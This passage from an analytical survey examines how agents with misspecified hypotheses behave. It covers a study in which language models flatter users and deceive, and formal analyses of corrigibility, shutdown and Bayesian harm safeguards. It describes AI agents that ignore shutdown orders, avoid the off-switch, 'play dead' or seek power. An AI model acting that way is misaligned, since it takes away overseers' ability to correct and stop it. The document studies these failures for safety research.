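where σ(x) is the probability of action x and the sum runs over all actions. A hypothesis can be badly wrong about an action that the agent never takes without moving any farther away. With several players, each player's strategy has to meet both conditions. The more familiar Nash equilibrium keeps the first condition and replaces the second with correct beliefs.

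The agent that keeps switching has only one equilibrium, in which it takes A and B equally often, with even weights and an expected success rate of 70% for each. For the agent with the pessimistic hypotheses, "always A" and "always B" are both equilibria.

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a firm occasionally makes a bad choice and never stops doing so. The firm can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The firm assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true line, 42 − 4 × price, is steeper than any the firm allows. If the firm always charged 2, its best-fitting line would be 40 − 3 × price, which predicts a revenue of 100 at the high price, so the firm would want to try 10. In the only equilibrium, the firm charges 10 one time in 36, believes that either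 price brings in about 67, and earns an average of 1.33 less per period than it would by always charging 2.

Excluding a hypothesis may do no harm if the remaining ones can still match the one quantity that the decision depends on. In another example, a worker under a progressive tax believes that tax rises with income in a straight line. The right amount of effort depends only on the tax on the next dollar. If random variation in income follows a bell curve, the best-fitting line has exactly the right slope at the worker's own income, so the worker makes the best choice. A worker who also assumes that the line passes through zero confuses the average tax rate with the rate on the next dollar and works too much.

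Behaviour can also create the evidence for a false belief. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who ignores regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad performances to be followed by more ordinary ones. Students do worse after praise and better after criticism, but only because the instructor praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. The instructor concludes that criticism works and becomes too critical. More experience of the same kind supports this conclusion.

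Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under conditions much like those for Berk's theorem, every game has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also prove that if players' behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. But learning may never reach some of these equilibria, whatever reasonable prior the players start from. Esponda and Pouzo can guarantee convergence to any given equilibrium only when players consider just the current payoff and make mistakes that fade over time.

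### When behaviour never settles

The switching agent's choices do not converge, so the theorem about convergence doesn't apply to them directly. Esponda and colleagues instead track the share of past choices that went to each action. If B's share is below half, "B is better" fits the record better, so the agent chooses B and its share rises. If B's share is above half, it falls. The share therefore settles at one half while the agent keeps switching. They prove this kind of convergence in a similar example, where an agent wrongly believes its two actions have the same effect.

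In general, they show that the shares approximately follow the rule

rate of change of shares = best choice given the nearest hypotheses − current shares

with time on a logarithmic scale. If the shares converge, they converge to an equilibrium, in a slightly broader sense that lets different actions rest on different beliefs.

With three actions, even the shares may keep moving. In one example, evidence from the first action makes the second look best, evidence from the second favours the third, and evidence from the third favours the first. Equal shares are an equilibrium, but the agent never reaches it. Because a share is an average over the whole past, changing it takes longer and longer, so each spell of a single action lasts longer than the one before. An auditor who watched for only a short time could easily conclude that the agent had settled on one action.

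Their results are more reassuring when a single number distinguishes the hypotheses. If each mix of actions has just one nearest hypothesis and there are finitely many equilibrium beliefs, the agent's beliefs always converge. Its actions may also converge when beliefs reinforce themselves. For example, a buyer who offers more attracts better goods, so it thinks more highly of the goods on the market and becomes willing to offer more again. Such a buyer generally settles on a single price, though not necessarily the best one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a survey, reports that the stable outcomes in many studies of this kind are Berk-Nash equilibria or a subset of them.

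### Deciding as if every hypothesis might be wrong

All these agents choose as if one of their hypotheses were true. An agent could instead allow that none is. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, separates this worry about misspecification from risk, which is uncertainty about outcomes when the probabilities are known, and from ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which hypothesis in a set is right.

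Under maxmin, an older decision rule for handling ambiguity, an agent values each action at its worst expected payoff over the set. The agent that keeps switching therefore values both A and B at 60 cents, which happens to be correct, and takes the sure 65 cents. But maxmin ignores everything outside the set, so the agent would still value both actions at 60 cents if they really succeeded 40% of the time.

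The economists Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci have developed a rule that also looks outside the set. As Formenti describes it, the agent starts with hypotheses that it can defend on substantive grounds but fears that they are all wrong. It values an action under each hypothesis pessimistically, with a penalty for straying too far from that hypothesis, and then combines the values. If KL divergence measures the distance, the value under hypothesis h is

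the minimum over p of [expected payoff under p + λ × KL(p, h)]

The search covers every distribution p, including those the designers have barred. A large λ means the agent trusts its hypotheses, and the rule approaches ordinary expected payoff as λ grows.

With λ equal to 1 dollar, an 80% chance of winning 1 dollar is worth 70 cents and a 60% chance is worth 48 cents. One simple way to combine these values is to average them with even weights, which makes A and B worth 59 cents each. The agent therefore takes the sure 65 cents. This is the right choice, and the agent makes it without learning the true success rates. The rule seems well suited to deliberate exclusions, because it protects the agent against a barred possibility without requiring a model of how that possibility works.

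This caution can cost the agent money. If B succeeded 80% of the time, the agent would still take the 65 cents and give up 15 cents on average each time. It would never find this out, because taking the sure payment gives it no information about B. Formenti studies steady states of this sort in games, where the feedback from players' choices cannot refute the beliefs that led to those choices. He finds that more informative feedback shrinks the set of such states, but that greater aversion to uncertainty has no similarly consistent effect.

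The economist Giacomo Lanzani has proposed making an agent's concern about misspecification fall when its hypotheses explain past data well and rise when they don't. The switching agent could then begin by trying A and B, and become more cautious as unexplained failures accumulated.

### Epistemic traps

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use Berk-Nash theory to explain why language models flatter users, make things up and deceive. They argue that these behaviours are rational choices, not errors, for an agent whose class of hypotheses excludes the truth.

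The main concept Xu and colleagues use is Berk-Nash rationalizability, from later work by Esponda and Pouzo. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a set of actions in which each is a best choice under some belief that fits the data from some mix of actions in the set. The concept covers behaviour that cycles as well as behaviour that settles. One can find all the rationalizable actions by starting with every possible action and repeatedly removing those that are not a best choice under any belief that fits data from the remaining actions. Under standard conditions, any action a Bayesian learner keeps taking in the long run is rationalizable, so Xu and colleagues call an AI safe if no unsafe action is rationalizable.

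In their model of sycophancy, an agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and the user then approves or doesn't. The agent assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. It can't represent a user who likes both responses or neither. If the agent agrees a fraction π of the time, its best estimate is

θ = π × (approval rate for agreeing) + (1 − π) × (1 − approval rate for correcting)

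and it agrees whenever θ exceeds one half. The long-run behaviour depends on which of the true approval rates are above 50%:

| Agreeing wins approval | Correcting wins approval | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Less than half the time | Always agrees |
| Less than half the time | More than half the time | Always corrects |
| More than half the time | More than half the time | Can settle on either |
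| Less than half the time | Less than half the time | Keeps switching |

The last two rows match the earlier examples of hypotheses that are too pessimistic and too optimistic. For instance, if agreeing wins approval 60% of the time and correcting wins it 90% of the time, an agent that has always agreed estimates θ at 0.6. It expects a correction to win approval only 40% of the time, so it doesn't try one. An agent that knew the true rates would always correct. To rule out flattery in this model, it is therefore not enough to reward honesty more than flattery, because flattery must also fail more than half the time.

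The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the assumption that the two rates add to one. Xu and colleagues present this assumption as a simple, representative case, not as something they measured in a language model. Their account of hallucination uses the same equations, with "fluent but false" in place of "agreeing", so it adds no separate support.

In the model of deception, the agent gets 100 if it deceives successfully, −100 if its deception is detected, and 10 if it is honest. Deception is therefore worthwhile if the chance of detection is below (100 − 10)/200, or 45%. The agent is allowed to consider only chances of detection within some range. If the whole range is below 45%, it always deceives, however often it is caught, and if the whole range is above 45%, it never does. If the range includes values on both sides and the true chance is above 45%, honesty is an equilibrium,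 but deception is still rationalizable.

Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should make an agent unable to hold beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. They suggest, for example, a separate risk-assessing module that can't output a risk below some minimum. This deliberate exclusion works in their model whatever the true chance of detection, but the minimum needed to prevent deception depends on the payoffs. A minimum of 50% is enough when successful deception has a payoff of 100. If the payoff is 200, the minimum needed rises to 63%, and an agent that believes the chance is 50% will deceive. Designers would therefore have to know the largest payoff that deception could ever offer the agent.

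Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, in more than 30,000 trials. They did not retrain the models. In each of 50 rounds, they showed the model its last ten choices and their results, then had it choose again.

In the deception experiment, the prompts supplied the models' beliefs about the risk of being caught. One prompt put the risk below 10% and included the words "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". Models given this prompt deceived almost every time, even when detection was certain. Another prompt put the risk above 90% and called safety the highest priority, and models given it almost never deceived, even when detection was impossible. These results fit the theory, but they would also follow if the models were simply obeying instructions. The second prompt also changed the models'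 stated priorities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of priorities from the effect of beliefs.

The sycophancy experiment is more informative, because the prompt asked the models only to maximize a satisfaction score and to learn from the history what was rewarded. Xu and colleagues varied the approval rates for correcting and agreeing with users over a ten-by-ten grid, and the results followed the pattern in the table. The models mostly corrected users when only corrections were usually rewarded, and mostly agreed when only agreement was. When both rates were high, their behaviour varied widely between runs. They switched between correcting and agreeing most often when both rates were low.

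An agent that excludes no hypotheses can produce the same pattern, though. For example, an agent might remember only the last ten rounds, treat the two approval rates as independent, start with every value of each equally likely, and always choose the action with the higher estimate. If its last ten choices were all agreements and six won approval, it estimates an approval rate of 7/12, or 58%, for agreeing. Its estimate for correcting is 50%, because it remembers no corrections, so it keeps agreeing even if corrections would win approval 90% of the time. When both true rates are low, the estimate for its current action soon drops below 50% and it switches, then forgets the old failures as new rounds replace them. Short memory and a lack of exploration would therefore explain the results about as well. Xu and colleagues compared the models only with an agent that already knows the true rates,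 which doesn't rule out this explanation.

Sycophancy outside the laboratory can be explained even more simply. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer agreement, a learner with a good model of those people will learn to agree. Xu and colleagues themselves note that human preference data often favour agreement.

A different experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a model sees a record of 100 rounds in which 54 of 90 agreements and nine of ten corrections won approval. An agent that requires the two approval rates to add up to one estimates θ at 55/100 and agrees with the user. An agent that treats the rates as independent estimates 60% for agreeing and 83% for correcting, so it corrects the user. If language models agreed after seeing that record, that would be much better evidence that their hypotheses exclude the truth.

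## Safety guarantees that assume the truth is permitted

Xu and colleagues suggested making an AI safer by barring beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This can undermine other safeguards that depend on those beliefs. Several proposals for controlling an AI come with proofs, many of which assume that the agent gives the true hypothesis a positive prior. If designers bar a hypothesis that turns out to be true, those proofs no longer apply.

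### Why an uncertain agent obeys

In the off-switch game, devised by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent has a plan but isn't sure its owner would like the result. As *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes it, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. Suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case it is and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the owner blocks the plan whenever it is bad.

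In this game, a shutdown command is evidence that the plan is bad. If the owner chooses wrongly one time in ten, a command raises the agent's probability that the plan is bad from 40% to 86%. The plan's expected value drops to about −7, so the agent stops even without a rule requiring it to obey.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this result weakens if the human is irrational or the agent is overconfident. With the numbers above, waiting beats acting as long as the owner errs less than 40% of the time. If the agent is 95% sure that the plan is good, waiting is better only if the owner errs less than 5% of the time. If the agent's designers have barred every hypothesis on which the plan is bad, the agent gains nothing by waiting and will treat any shutdown command as a mistake.

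A ban on modelling people could have this effect, because a command is informative only to an agent that can connect it with what someone wants. Suppose the nurse presses a button to stop the household battery from charging. A program that can't represent anything about people would treat the press as just another electrical event. A crude rule such as "charging after a press is usually worth less" would restore the reason to stop, if the designers permit the rule and the program has some way to learn it.

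An agent may disobey even when it is allowed to consider the true hypothesis. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies agents and humans who each see only part of the situation, and finds that the agent may avoid shutdown because it may reasonably think the human would have let it continue if they had seen what it saw.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the command stops being evidence. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework in which an AI learns what a person values from that person's behaviour. In the example, the AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

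| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to the faulty AI | 2 | 54 |

The human recommends an action, and the AI decides whether to follow the advice. A working AI follows it and gets an average reward of about 1.5. The faulty AI is also unsure about θ, but its hypotheses don't include the true reward function. It takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In the 5% of cases where the AI is faulty and θ is 1, the loss is 50. These cases lower the average reward by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases could add to it.

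Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the AI has started on the risky course. This doesn't help, because no value of θ makes shutting down the best choice under the faulty reward function. The AI can only treat the order as an error, which gives it no information about θ. When θ is 1, it has to treat both the recommendation of the safe action and the shutdown order as errors. Carey's AI assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time, so two such errors have a probability of less than one in 10,000, but the AI has no other hypothesis to consider.

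Even a small prior on the true reward function would have been enough to make the AI shut down when ordered. Suppose it gave the true reward function a prior of 1% and the faulty one 99%, and expected a mistaken order one time in 200. A shutdown order would raise the probability it assigned to heading for −50 from 0.5% to 50%. The expected value of continuing would be about −11, so it would shut down. In Carey's example, the designers leave out the true reward function by accident, but the arithmetic would be the same if they had done so on purpose.

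Hard-coding the AI to shut down on command also helps. The human can always recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. This earns 1 when the AI works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty AI will avoid the point where the shutdown button works if it can find a route around it. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains large errors.

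### When obedience costs value

Complete obedience also has a drawback, because people sometimes give bad orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that receives orders from a person and chooses whether to follow them. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as the speed and scenery of a route. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong action, and the robot estimates the weights from the orders.

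"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the best robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders, given a correct model, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying. An error-prone person leaves more room for improvement in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn from that person's orders.

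Leaving out a feature can reverse the result. Suppose the robot models only speed, and the person orders the second-fastest of three routes because it is the prettiest. Some weight on speed would explain an order for the fastest route or the slowest, but no weight ranks the second-fastest above both. The robot will therefore never follow the order, however often the person repeats it.

In simulations with ten true features, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still eventually reached the maximum benefit. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to give a robot too many features than too few. Designers who bar a feature on purpose go against that advice and can expect the robot to dismiss some sensible orders.

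A wrong belief about how error-prone the person is can do less harm. It does not change the actions of a robot that uses the best-fitting weights, although it can change those of a robot that averages over its full posterior.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that had been the first order it ever received. A robot that has the right features and uses the best-fitting weights would nearly always have done so. If the robot would have followed clearly fewer, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did little harm when none were.

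Carey describes a robot that passes this test and is still dangerous. It uses the same label for a good action and a bad one, and cannot distinguish them. When the person repeatedly chooses the good action, the robot predicts the choice perfectly, but when the robot itself acts, it performs the bad one. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely. As with the barometer, a test can reveal a missing distinction only if the test includes that distinction.

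Some later work includes model error in the guarantee. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) derives a limit on an agent's failures that includes the term 4ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the per-step error in the agent's learned reward and γ is the discount factor for future steps. With γ at 0.99, this term is 400 times the per-step error, so the limit is useful only if that error is very small.

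### A bound on the chance of harm

Another approach puts a separate safeguard between the agent and the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a Bayesian system that estimates the chance of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Nobody knows the true chance, because nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They prove upper bounds on it under these assumptions:

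- The system can list its candidate theories, although the list may be infinite.
- The true theory is on the list and has a positive prior.
- Every theory gives a probability of harm for every proposed action.
- The system can compute the theories' current weights exactly.

The observations don't have to be independent. The proof first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior. This holds because, when the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its weight never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare 1 divided by the weight to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever multiplies by 20 is at most one in 20. So if the true theory starts with a weight of 0.1, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight never falls below 0.005.

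Now multiply each theory's weight by the chance of harm it predicts. The product for the true theory can't exceed the largest product on the list. Dividing by the lowest weight that the true theory is likely to have gives

true chance of harm ≤ (largest product) / (δ × prior weight of the truth)

Suppose δ is 0.05 and the largest product is 0.0001. The bound then depends on the prior as follows:

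| Prior weight of the truth | Bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.4% |
| 1/10 | 2% |
| 1/100 | 20% |
| 1/1,000 | 200%, so no information |
| 0 | Infinite, so no information |

This bound is much more sensitive to the prior than the earlier bound on log loss, which grows with ln(1/prior weight). Reducing the prior weight from 1/10 to 1/1,000 adds 4.6 nats to the log-loss bound but multiplies this one by 100.

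A sharper version replaces the division with a shortlist. The system ranks theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest estimate of harm from any theory on the shortlist is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

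When the true theory has a smaller prior, this version needs a smaller α, which makes it less useful because more theories can block an action. If the leading theory has 10% of the weight, the shortlist can hold about 460 theories when α is 0.005 and about 4,600 when α is 0.0005, and any of them can block an action. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no positive α is small enough. Designers have to choose α without knowing which theory is true, so they need some confidence that their prior gives the true theory enough weight.

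### Caution against usefulness

Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguard on a gambling machine with ten possible actions. The payouts depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there were 1,024 theories, all with equal priors. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game. With α close to zero, the safeguard blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler safeguard that averages the theories' estimates of harm.

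The proof guarantees 95% safety here only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At values that low, the safeguard blocks almost everything. The guarantee seems to require far more caution than is practical for the agent, even in a game where the truth is one of only 1,024 possibilities. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems.

Excluding the truth can cause the opposite problem. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing harm, but the designers permit only theories that put the chance at 1% or 20%. The 1% theory is nearer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.041 nats against 0.094, so Bayes' rule eventually favours it. With α at 0.005, the 20% theory falls off the shortlist after about 100 observations. The safeguard was safe at the start, but from then on, what it has learned leads it to approve an action five times as dangerous as it estimates.

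Excluding a theory might also leave a safeguard unable to distinguish harm from the record of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory that predicts harm and another that predicts what monitoring equipment will record as harm. As long as the equipment works, no observation favours either theory. If both are permitted and α is small enough, both stay on the shortlist, so the safeguard can block a first attempt to tamper with the equipment if the first theory counts tampering as harm. If designers have barred that theory, perhaps because it requires a model of people's welfare, the safeguard has no basis for blocking the attempt.

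### Later attempts to relax the assumption

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that training a predictor to match the Bayesian posterior produces a dangerous one instead. The truth's prior weight doesn't appear in the bound, which is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialized predictors with similar training losses. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share is one in a billion and training raises it at most a thousandfold, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million.

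However, this bound measures danger by the posterior rather than by the truth. In the example with the 5% risk, a predictor that estimated the risk at 1% would match the posterior perfectly and count as safe. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards. They still require at least one model in the class to be correct and every model to have a positive prior. They defend this by pointing out that their models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, but designers who bar some of those models can't rely on that defence.

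The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a large negative reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and could lose a great deal. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this.

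They prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never brings about a given kind of event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event, but it doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment. The safety bound for an earlier design by Cohen and Marcus Hutter did depend on the environment's complexity.

The truth's prior weight still affects how useful the agent is. The expected number of times it defers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/prior weight). With L at 999 and γ at 0.9, this is about 69,000 for a prior weight of one in a thousand and 138,000 for one in a million. If the prior weight is zero, there is no limit, so the agent might defer forever.

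The safety proof relies on the agent's prior including many hypotheses that predict disaster, not on the weight of the true environment. The prior includes every environment that a computer program can describe, so for any simple new event, some hypothesis predicts that disaster will follow. If designers barred all hypotheses about people, the agent might have no reason to avoid events that only those hypotheses can describe. Barring hypotheses can therefore weaken the guarantee even when all of them are false. The guarantee also has drawbacks, because the agent avoids good new events as well as bad ones, and no computer can run the agent exactly.

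### Acting as if an event cannot happen

Designers can avoid these problems with the prior by leaving the agent's beliefs alone and changing its rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call one such method "effective disbelief". The agent keeps its full model of the world but receives a fixed reward c whenever some event Z happens. Its expected reward is

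P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × (expected ordinary reward if Z does not happen)

If the agent can't influence Z, its choices affect only the last factor. It therefore does whatever earns the most if Z doesn't happen, exactly as it would if it believed Z was impossible.

Suppose Z is the coin landing heads, which happens 70% of the time. The agent would pay 99 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar on tails, because it doesn't care what it loses when the coin lands heads. In real money, it loses an average of 69 cents per ticket. But only its rewards have changed, so it can still forecast heads at 70% and learn from each flip, unlike an agent that gave heads a probability of zero.

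Armstrong and O'Rourke show how this can be useful with the example of a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Half the guests are old enough to drink, and judging a guest's age by appearance gives the right answer two times in three. Staff check 1% of guests and penalize the robot for mistakes. Because the robot also earns rewards for selling drinks, it does best by giving everyone a wristband. If its reward counts only when staff check a guest, it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. It then acts as if checks always happen, although it still assigns them a low probability.

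The method works badly when the disregarded event happens and someone needs the agent to respond well. Suppose the household program gets a fixed reward on every early-shift day. Before it has any evidence about the next morning, it correctly forecasts a 50% chance that the kettle will go on, but plans the battery's charging as if the chance were 10%. If the lights then go out by nine, an early shift is certain, and the program's reward will be the same whatever it does. It therefore has no reason to charge the battery or do anything else in particular. For an agent that assigns early shifts zero probability, the corresponding formula divides by zero when the lights go out by nine. Designers would need a separate rule for early-shift days.

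The equivalence also fails if the agent can influence the event, as it often can with its own shutdown. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 and the fixed reward for being off is 4. By reducing the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%, the agent raises its expected reward from 7 to 9.4. An agent that truly thought shutdown impossible would expect 10 either way and would have no reason to interfere. Armstrong and O'Rourke offer other methods for such cases, including one that ties the reward to what would have happened under a fixed default policy. But they assume that the agent knows the true model of the world, so these methods don't fully avoid the problem of realizability.

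Carey tried giving the AI a reward on shutdown equal to what it would have expected to receive by continuing from that point. If avoiding the button lowers the AI's total reward even slightly, the AI leaves the button alone and the human can stop it. If avoiding the button raises the total slightly, perhaps because the AI can use the button's parts for something else, the AI avoids the button and the loss of 50 recurs. Making the AI exactly indifferent doesn't solve this, because its rewards then don't determine whether it avoids the button.

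Ebtekar and Cohen describe another problem with an agent that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. The agent has no direct reason to protect the button, but it may learn that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it. The agent might then "play dead" when the operator presses the button, or seek power so that it never has to. Barring the agent from modelling its operator might prevent this, but could also remove its reason to treat a shutdown command as evidence.

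## Simulations in which the excluded truth is known

The theorems so far mostly describe the worst case or the long run. A simulation can show what happens after 50 or 100 observations. The experimenter chooses the true hypothesis, generates data from it, and gives the data to an agent that isn't allowed to consider that hypothesis. The experimenter can then run the same agent on data from a hypothesis it is allowed to consider. If the agent predicts well in the second case and badly in the first, the exclusion caused the bad predictions. Nobody can be this sure with real data, where bad predictions might also come from a poor prior or an unnoticed mistake.

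### An exclusion that looks harmless

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied an agent learning how an outcome y depends on an input x. The agent couldn't represent something that seemed irrelevant to this task. For each observation, a computer tosses a fair coin. On heads, it picks x at random between −1 and 1 and draws y from a bell curve centered on zero. On tails, it sets both x and y to exactly zero. The true curve is therefore the flat line y = 0, and about half the measurements lie exactly on it.

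The agent may use polynomials of any degree up to 50, including the flat line, but it must assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere. This rules out every hypothesis in which some measurements are more precise than others. The restriction seems harmless if the only question is the shape of the curve. The best permitted hypothesis is the flat line with a noise variance halfway between the two true values. It has the right curve, correctly predicts its own average squared error, and has substantial prior weight.

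After 100 observations, ordinary Bayes favoured complicated curves that were far from flat. About 50 of those observations were noisy, and the rest were perfectly accurate. When Grünwald and van Ommen gave the agent only the noisy ones, it did very well, so adding the accurate ones had made its answer worse.

The accurate points do this by making low noise look likely. A polynomial of degree 50 has 51 coefficients, and it needs only one of those coefficients to pass through the origin, however many measurements lie there. The rest give it a lot of freedom to pass close to 50 scattered points. A curve that passes close to every point, combined with very low noise, gives the data a much higher probability than the flat line does. Because the agent can't conclude that the noise is low only at x = 0, it concludes that the noise is low everywhere and bends the curve to fit the points.

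In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the powers of x with independent random features. Only the first four features matter, and y is 0.1 times their sum plus noise. In one world the noise variance is always 1/40, as the agent's assumption requires. In the other, half the observations are exact zeros and the rest have a noise variance of 1/20. They tested agents with up to 50 or up to 100 features and averaged the results over 30 runs.

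When the noise was constant, ordinary Bayes performed very well, and doubling the number of available features made almost no difference. When the noise varied, it used too many features and underestimated how large its errors would be. With up to 50 features, its squared error over the first 100 observations was roughly 0.075, compared with roughly 0.025 for the best permitted hypothesis. Always predicting zero would have given an error of 0.045.

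Bayes eventually recovered, but it took much longer with 100 features than with 50. This fits the explanation above, since an agent with more features can closely fit more noisy points. A convergence theorem guarantees recovery when the number of features is finite. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but did not prove, that Bayes would never recover in regression with infinitely many features, which no simulation can include. Grünwald and Langford had already proved that Bayes never recovers in their more artificial classification problem.

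### Better log loss from worse curves

The failure is consistent with the mixture bound, which limits how far a Bayesian agent can fall behind its best hypothesis in log loss, because the agent was ahead on log loss for about the first 100 observations. In one run, its lead over the best permitted hypothesis had passed 30 nats by around the 90th observation. If one of the agent's own hypotheses were true, the chance of beating it by that much would be at most e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression", because a forecaster with a low log loss can compress the data into fewer bits.

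The agent gets this lead by averaging many curves that are permitted but wrong. All of them pass close to zero at x = 0, where half the data lie, and they differ elsewhere. The averaged forecast is therefore very narrow at x = 0 and wider at other points, which resembles the pattern of noise that the agent isn't allowed to represent.

Log loss can improve while the curve gets worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the best permitted hypothesis forecasts zero with a variance of 1/40 everywhere. At the exact points, the agent's forecast has a sixteenth of that variance, which lowers its log loss by 1.39 nats per point relative to that hypothesis. At the noisy points, its forecast has the same variance of 1/40 but is off centre by 0.2, which raises its log loss by 0.80 nats per point. On average, the agent's log loss is about 0.29 nats lower than the best permitted hypothesis's,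 but its squared error is 80% higher.

For any single hypothesis in this class with a given noise variance, a lower log loss means a lower squared error. Only mixtures can have a lower log loss and a higher squared error. Designers who monitored log loss alone would conclude that their agent was doing unusually well, even though it was badly wrong about the curve they cared about. To detect the error, they would have to score the curve itself, for example by squared error on new data.

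### How SafeBayes chooses a learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to lower the learning rate. At a rate of 0.4, a curve that fits the data better by 10 nats gets credit for only 4, so the prior's preference for simple curves counts for more. Their SafeBayes algorithm picks the rate from the data:

1. List some candidate rates. The main experiments used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, start from the prior and go through the observations in order.
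3. Before each observation, compute the weights that the agent would have at that rate, using only the earlier observations.
4. Compute each hypothesis's log loss on the new observation and average these losses using the weights.
5. Add up the averages over all the observations, and choose the rate with the lowest total.

SafeBayes works because of its fourth step, which computes the log loss of each hypothesis separately and then averages the losses. An ordinary Bayesian would average the forecasts first and then compute the log loss, which rewards the agent for mixing wrong curves and leads to a learning rate close to 1.

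If the coin agent puts equal weight on 0.5 and 0.8, a head gives its averaged forecast a loss of 0.43 nats, while the two hypotheses' separate losses average 0.46. This gap disappears when the hypotheses with most of the weight agree. In the regression example, the curves disagree widely at a learning rate of 1, so the gap is large, and a lower rate reduces it. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that, under some conditions, a Bayesian expects the gap to shrink quickly. A gap that stays large therefore suggests that the model is wrong, though their regression model doesn't meet the conditions of the proof.

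SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 in the polynomial example with 100 observations and in most runs of the main experiment with 50 features. It quickly found the right number of features. To reach a given squared error, it needed about twice as many observations as when the noise was constant. This is as good as one could expect, because half the observations carry almost no information. When the noise was constant, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

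SafeBayes has to recompute the weights for every rate after every observation, and its answer depends on the order of the data even when that order is arbitrary. Wu and Martin found that it can also produce intervals that are too narrow.

Standard model selection criteria and several forms of cross-validation, which judges a model by how well it predicts observations left out of the fitting, had severe problems with the same data and did no better than ordinary Bayes. Using cross-validation to choose the learning rate worked well when it scored squared error but very badly when it scored log loss. A simpler remedy was to fix the agent's assumed noise variance well above the best permitted value. The agent then can't become overconfident at x = 0, so it gains nothing from the wrong curves. Designers who know they have ruled out variable noise could do this in advance, at least if they know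 roughly how large the noise is.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen", and they tried many variations to see how much the results depended on its details. A uniform prior over the number of features gave indistinguishable results. Adding a little noise to the easy points reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In the model-averaging experiments, one standard prior protected Bayes from the problem until they raised the share of easy points.

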